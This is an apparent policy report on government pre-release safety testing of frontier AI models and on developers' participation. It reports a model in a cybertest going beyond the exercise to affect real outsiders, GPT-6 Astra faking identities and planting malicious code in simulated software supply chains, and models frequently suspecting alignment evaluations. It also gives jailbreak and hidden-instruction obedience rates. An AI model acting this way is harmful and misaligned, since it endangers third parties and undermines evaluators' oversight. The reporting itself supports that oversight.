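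In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI published its own account on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

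Developers worry that reviewers will leak a model. This incident added the risk that a reviewer will let the model affect outsiders during a test. The problem was partly Anthropic's, and the company acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour both contributed. The institute deserves credit for publishing an account of the episode, particularly as the American testers have stopped publishing their results.

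In simulations run by UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra invented false identities and slipped malicious code into mock open-source projects, where it would have reached anyone who used the software. Constantin (2026) reported this in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* on 29 September, almost four weeks after the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card has sections on the institute's evaluations, so OpenAI knew of at least some of the findings when it published it. Because review was voluntary, OpenAI alone decided whether such behaviour was acceptable in a product.

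In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved a harder test called Zero Energy. The test imitates a company network whose designers had reviewed its security and, unlike the designers of most practice networks, planted no weakness for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the testers had switched off the safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance. Its summary doesn't give the date the institute received the models.

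### When Washington asked developers to keep models from London

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

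On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Before the Politico report, Anthropic had appeared to decline to share its models on its own initiative. It had paused some outside hacking tests after the incident with Mythos 5, which could have explained the decision.

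An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before foreign partners got the models. The official said this was the administration's policy for every new frontier model because the companies are American. The policy must have been looser than the official suggested, because UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in time for a report dated 3 September. eWeek also points out that the institute had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations. Perhaps American testers had finished with both models first, or officials tightened the rule in September.

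The request mattered most for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that UK AISI would not get access to these models and that neither company had responded to questions. Anthropic had said of Mythos 5.1 only that it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

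The White House request is probably the main reason for Anthropic's decision, since Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and mentioned its talks with the government in the same announcement. The safety pause may have made it easier for Anthropic to agree. UK AISI lost access to a developer that had cooperated with it for two years, and Britain could only complain because Anthropic had made it no enforceable promises. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, had taken two Anthropic models off the market in June.

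A British law requiring access would have given Anthropic a reason to turn the White House down. It might also have subjected the company to contradictory orders from two governments, and Anthropic could have responded by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere.

Diplomacy worked faster, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute would keep its pre-release access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). It did so for at least one later model, Mythos 5.2, which it tested before Anthropic released it on 9 November (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). In 96%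 of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

### Chinese models

The American framework reportedly leaves out foreign developers, and CAISI has tested Chinese models only after their release. CAISI's first big study, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from China's DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the DeepSeek models had been out for eight months, and the newest for less than six weeks.

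CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission because the company publishes their weights. It found that they performed worse than the American models, especially on software and hacking tasks, and were much easier to misuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they worked with.

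The Commerce Department presented these results as a victory for American AI, so sceptics might suspect it chose a flattering comparison. Anyone can download the same weights and check the results, but outsiders can't do that with a classified test of an American model. CAISI later studied Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in much the same way.

Testing after release can warn customers away from a model and show officials how far behind Chinese developers are. It can't give defenders a head start, because criminals can download the model on the same day as CAISI. The timing will matter more as these models improve. In June 2026, Anthropic found that a newer Kimi model could already produce the exploit demonstration that had helped get Fable 5 suspended.

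There is no sign that anyone invited Chinese developers to submit models for American review, so it would be misleading to say they refused. At least one, Zhipu, has made voluntary safety promises abroad. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, although these did not require it to give a model to any government. American officials would probably struggle to find terms on which a Chinese company could hand an unreleased model to the NSA, and the Chinese government might well forbid it.

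### Why developers stayed out

Developers have rarely refused a review outright, and their stated reasons have little to do with what testers might find.

| Case | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and UK testing, early 2024 | Testing before release was hard to arrange |
| Meta and UK testing, 2024 | Companies should not face a different tester in every country |
| Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | None for the late access; it called the release experimental to explain the missing model card |
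| Meta and the EU code, 2025 | Legal uncertainty, and demands beyond the Act |
| xAI and two chapters of the EU code, 2025 | Harm to innovation, and overreach on copyright |
| Anthropic and UK testing, September 2026 | The White House reportedly asked it to wait |

A company that avoided a test because it expected to fail wouldn't say so, so the table can't rule out that motive. But what some companies did next makes their stated reasons believable. Anthropic started sharing its models once it had worked out how, and UK AISI got Mythos 5.2 after the White House changed its mind. Meta's case is harder to judge. In 2024 it complained about having too many testers and said it preferred the American one, but it was not among the companies that had signed testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026.

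Developers have faced only light penalties for not taking part. Google received a critical letter, and Meta and xAI took on a greater risk of trouble with European regulators. Anthropic, which did take part, has received the harshest treatment of any developer so far.

In the United States, no developer appears to have publicly refused review since the order. Every company that officials asked may have agreed, the government may have asked only the three or four companies most likely to agree, or a company may have avoided review in one of the quieter ways. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that when the White House announced in August that it had finished the framework, it did not disclose how it would measure models or when companies would start using the process. It is therefore impossible to tell which of the autumn's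 releases came under the framework and which came under the older CAISI agreements.

Nobody can calculate a participation rate from this, because the number of models that qualified and the number that officials tested are both secret. Britain has sometimes withheld details too. UK AISI's first published results, in May 2024, showed that all five models it tested were easy to jailbreak, but they identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell who had made them.

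The public record also depends heavily on what developers choose to mention. A company has more reason to thank a government tester in a safety report than to mention one it turned away. Anthropic had given UK AISI earlier models, so outsiders noticed that the institute had not tested Mythos 5.1. If a developer had never worked with the institute, the lack of testing would not have made the news.
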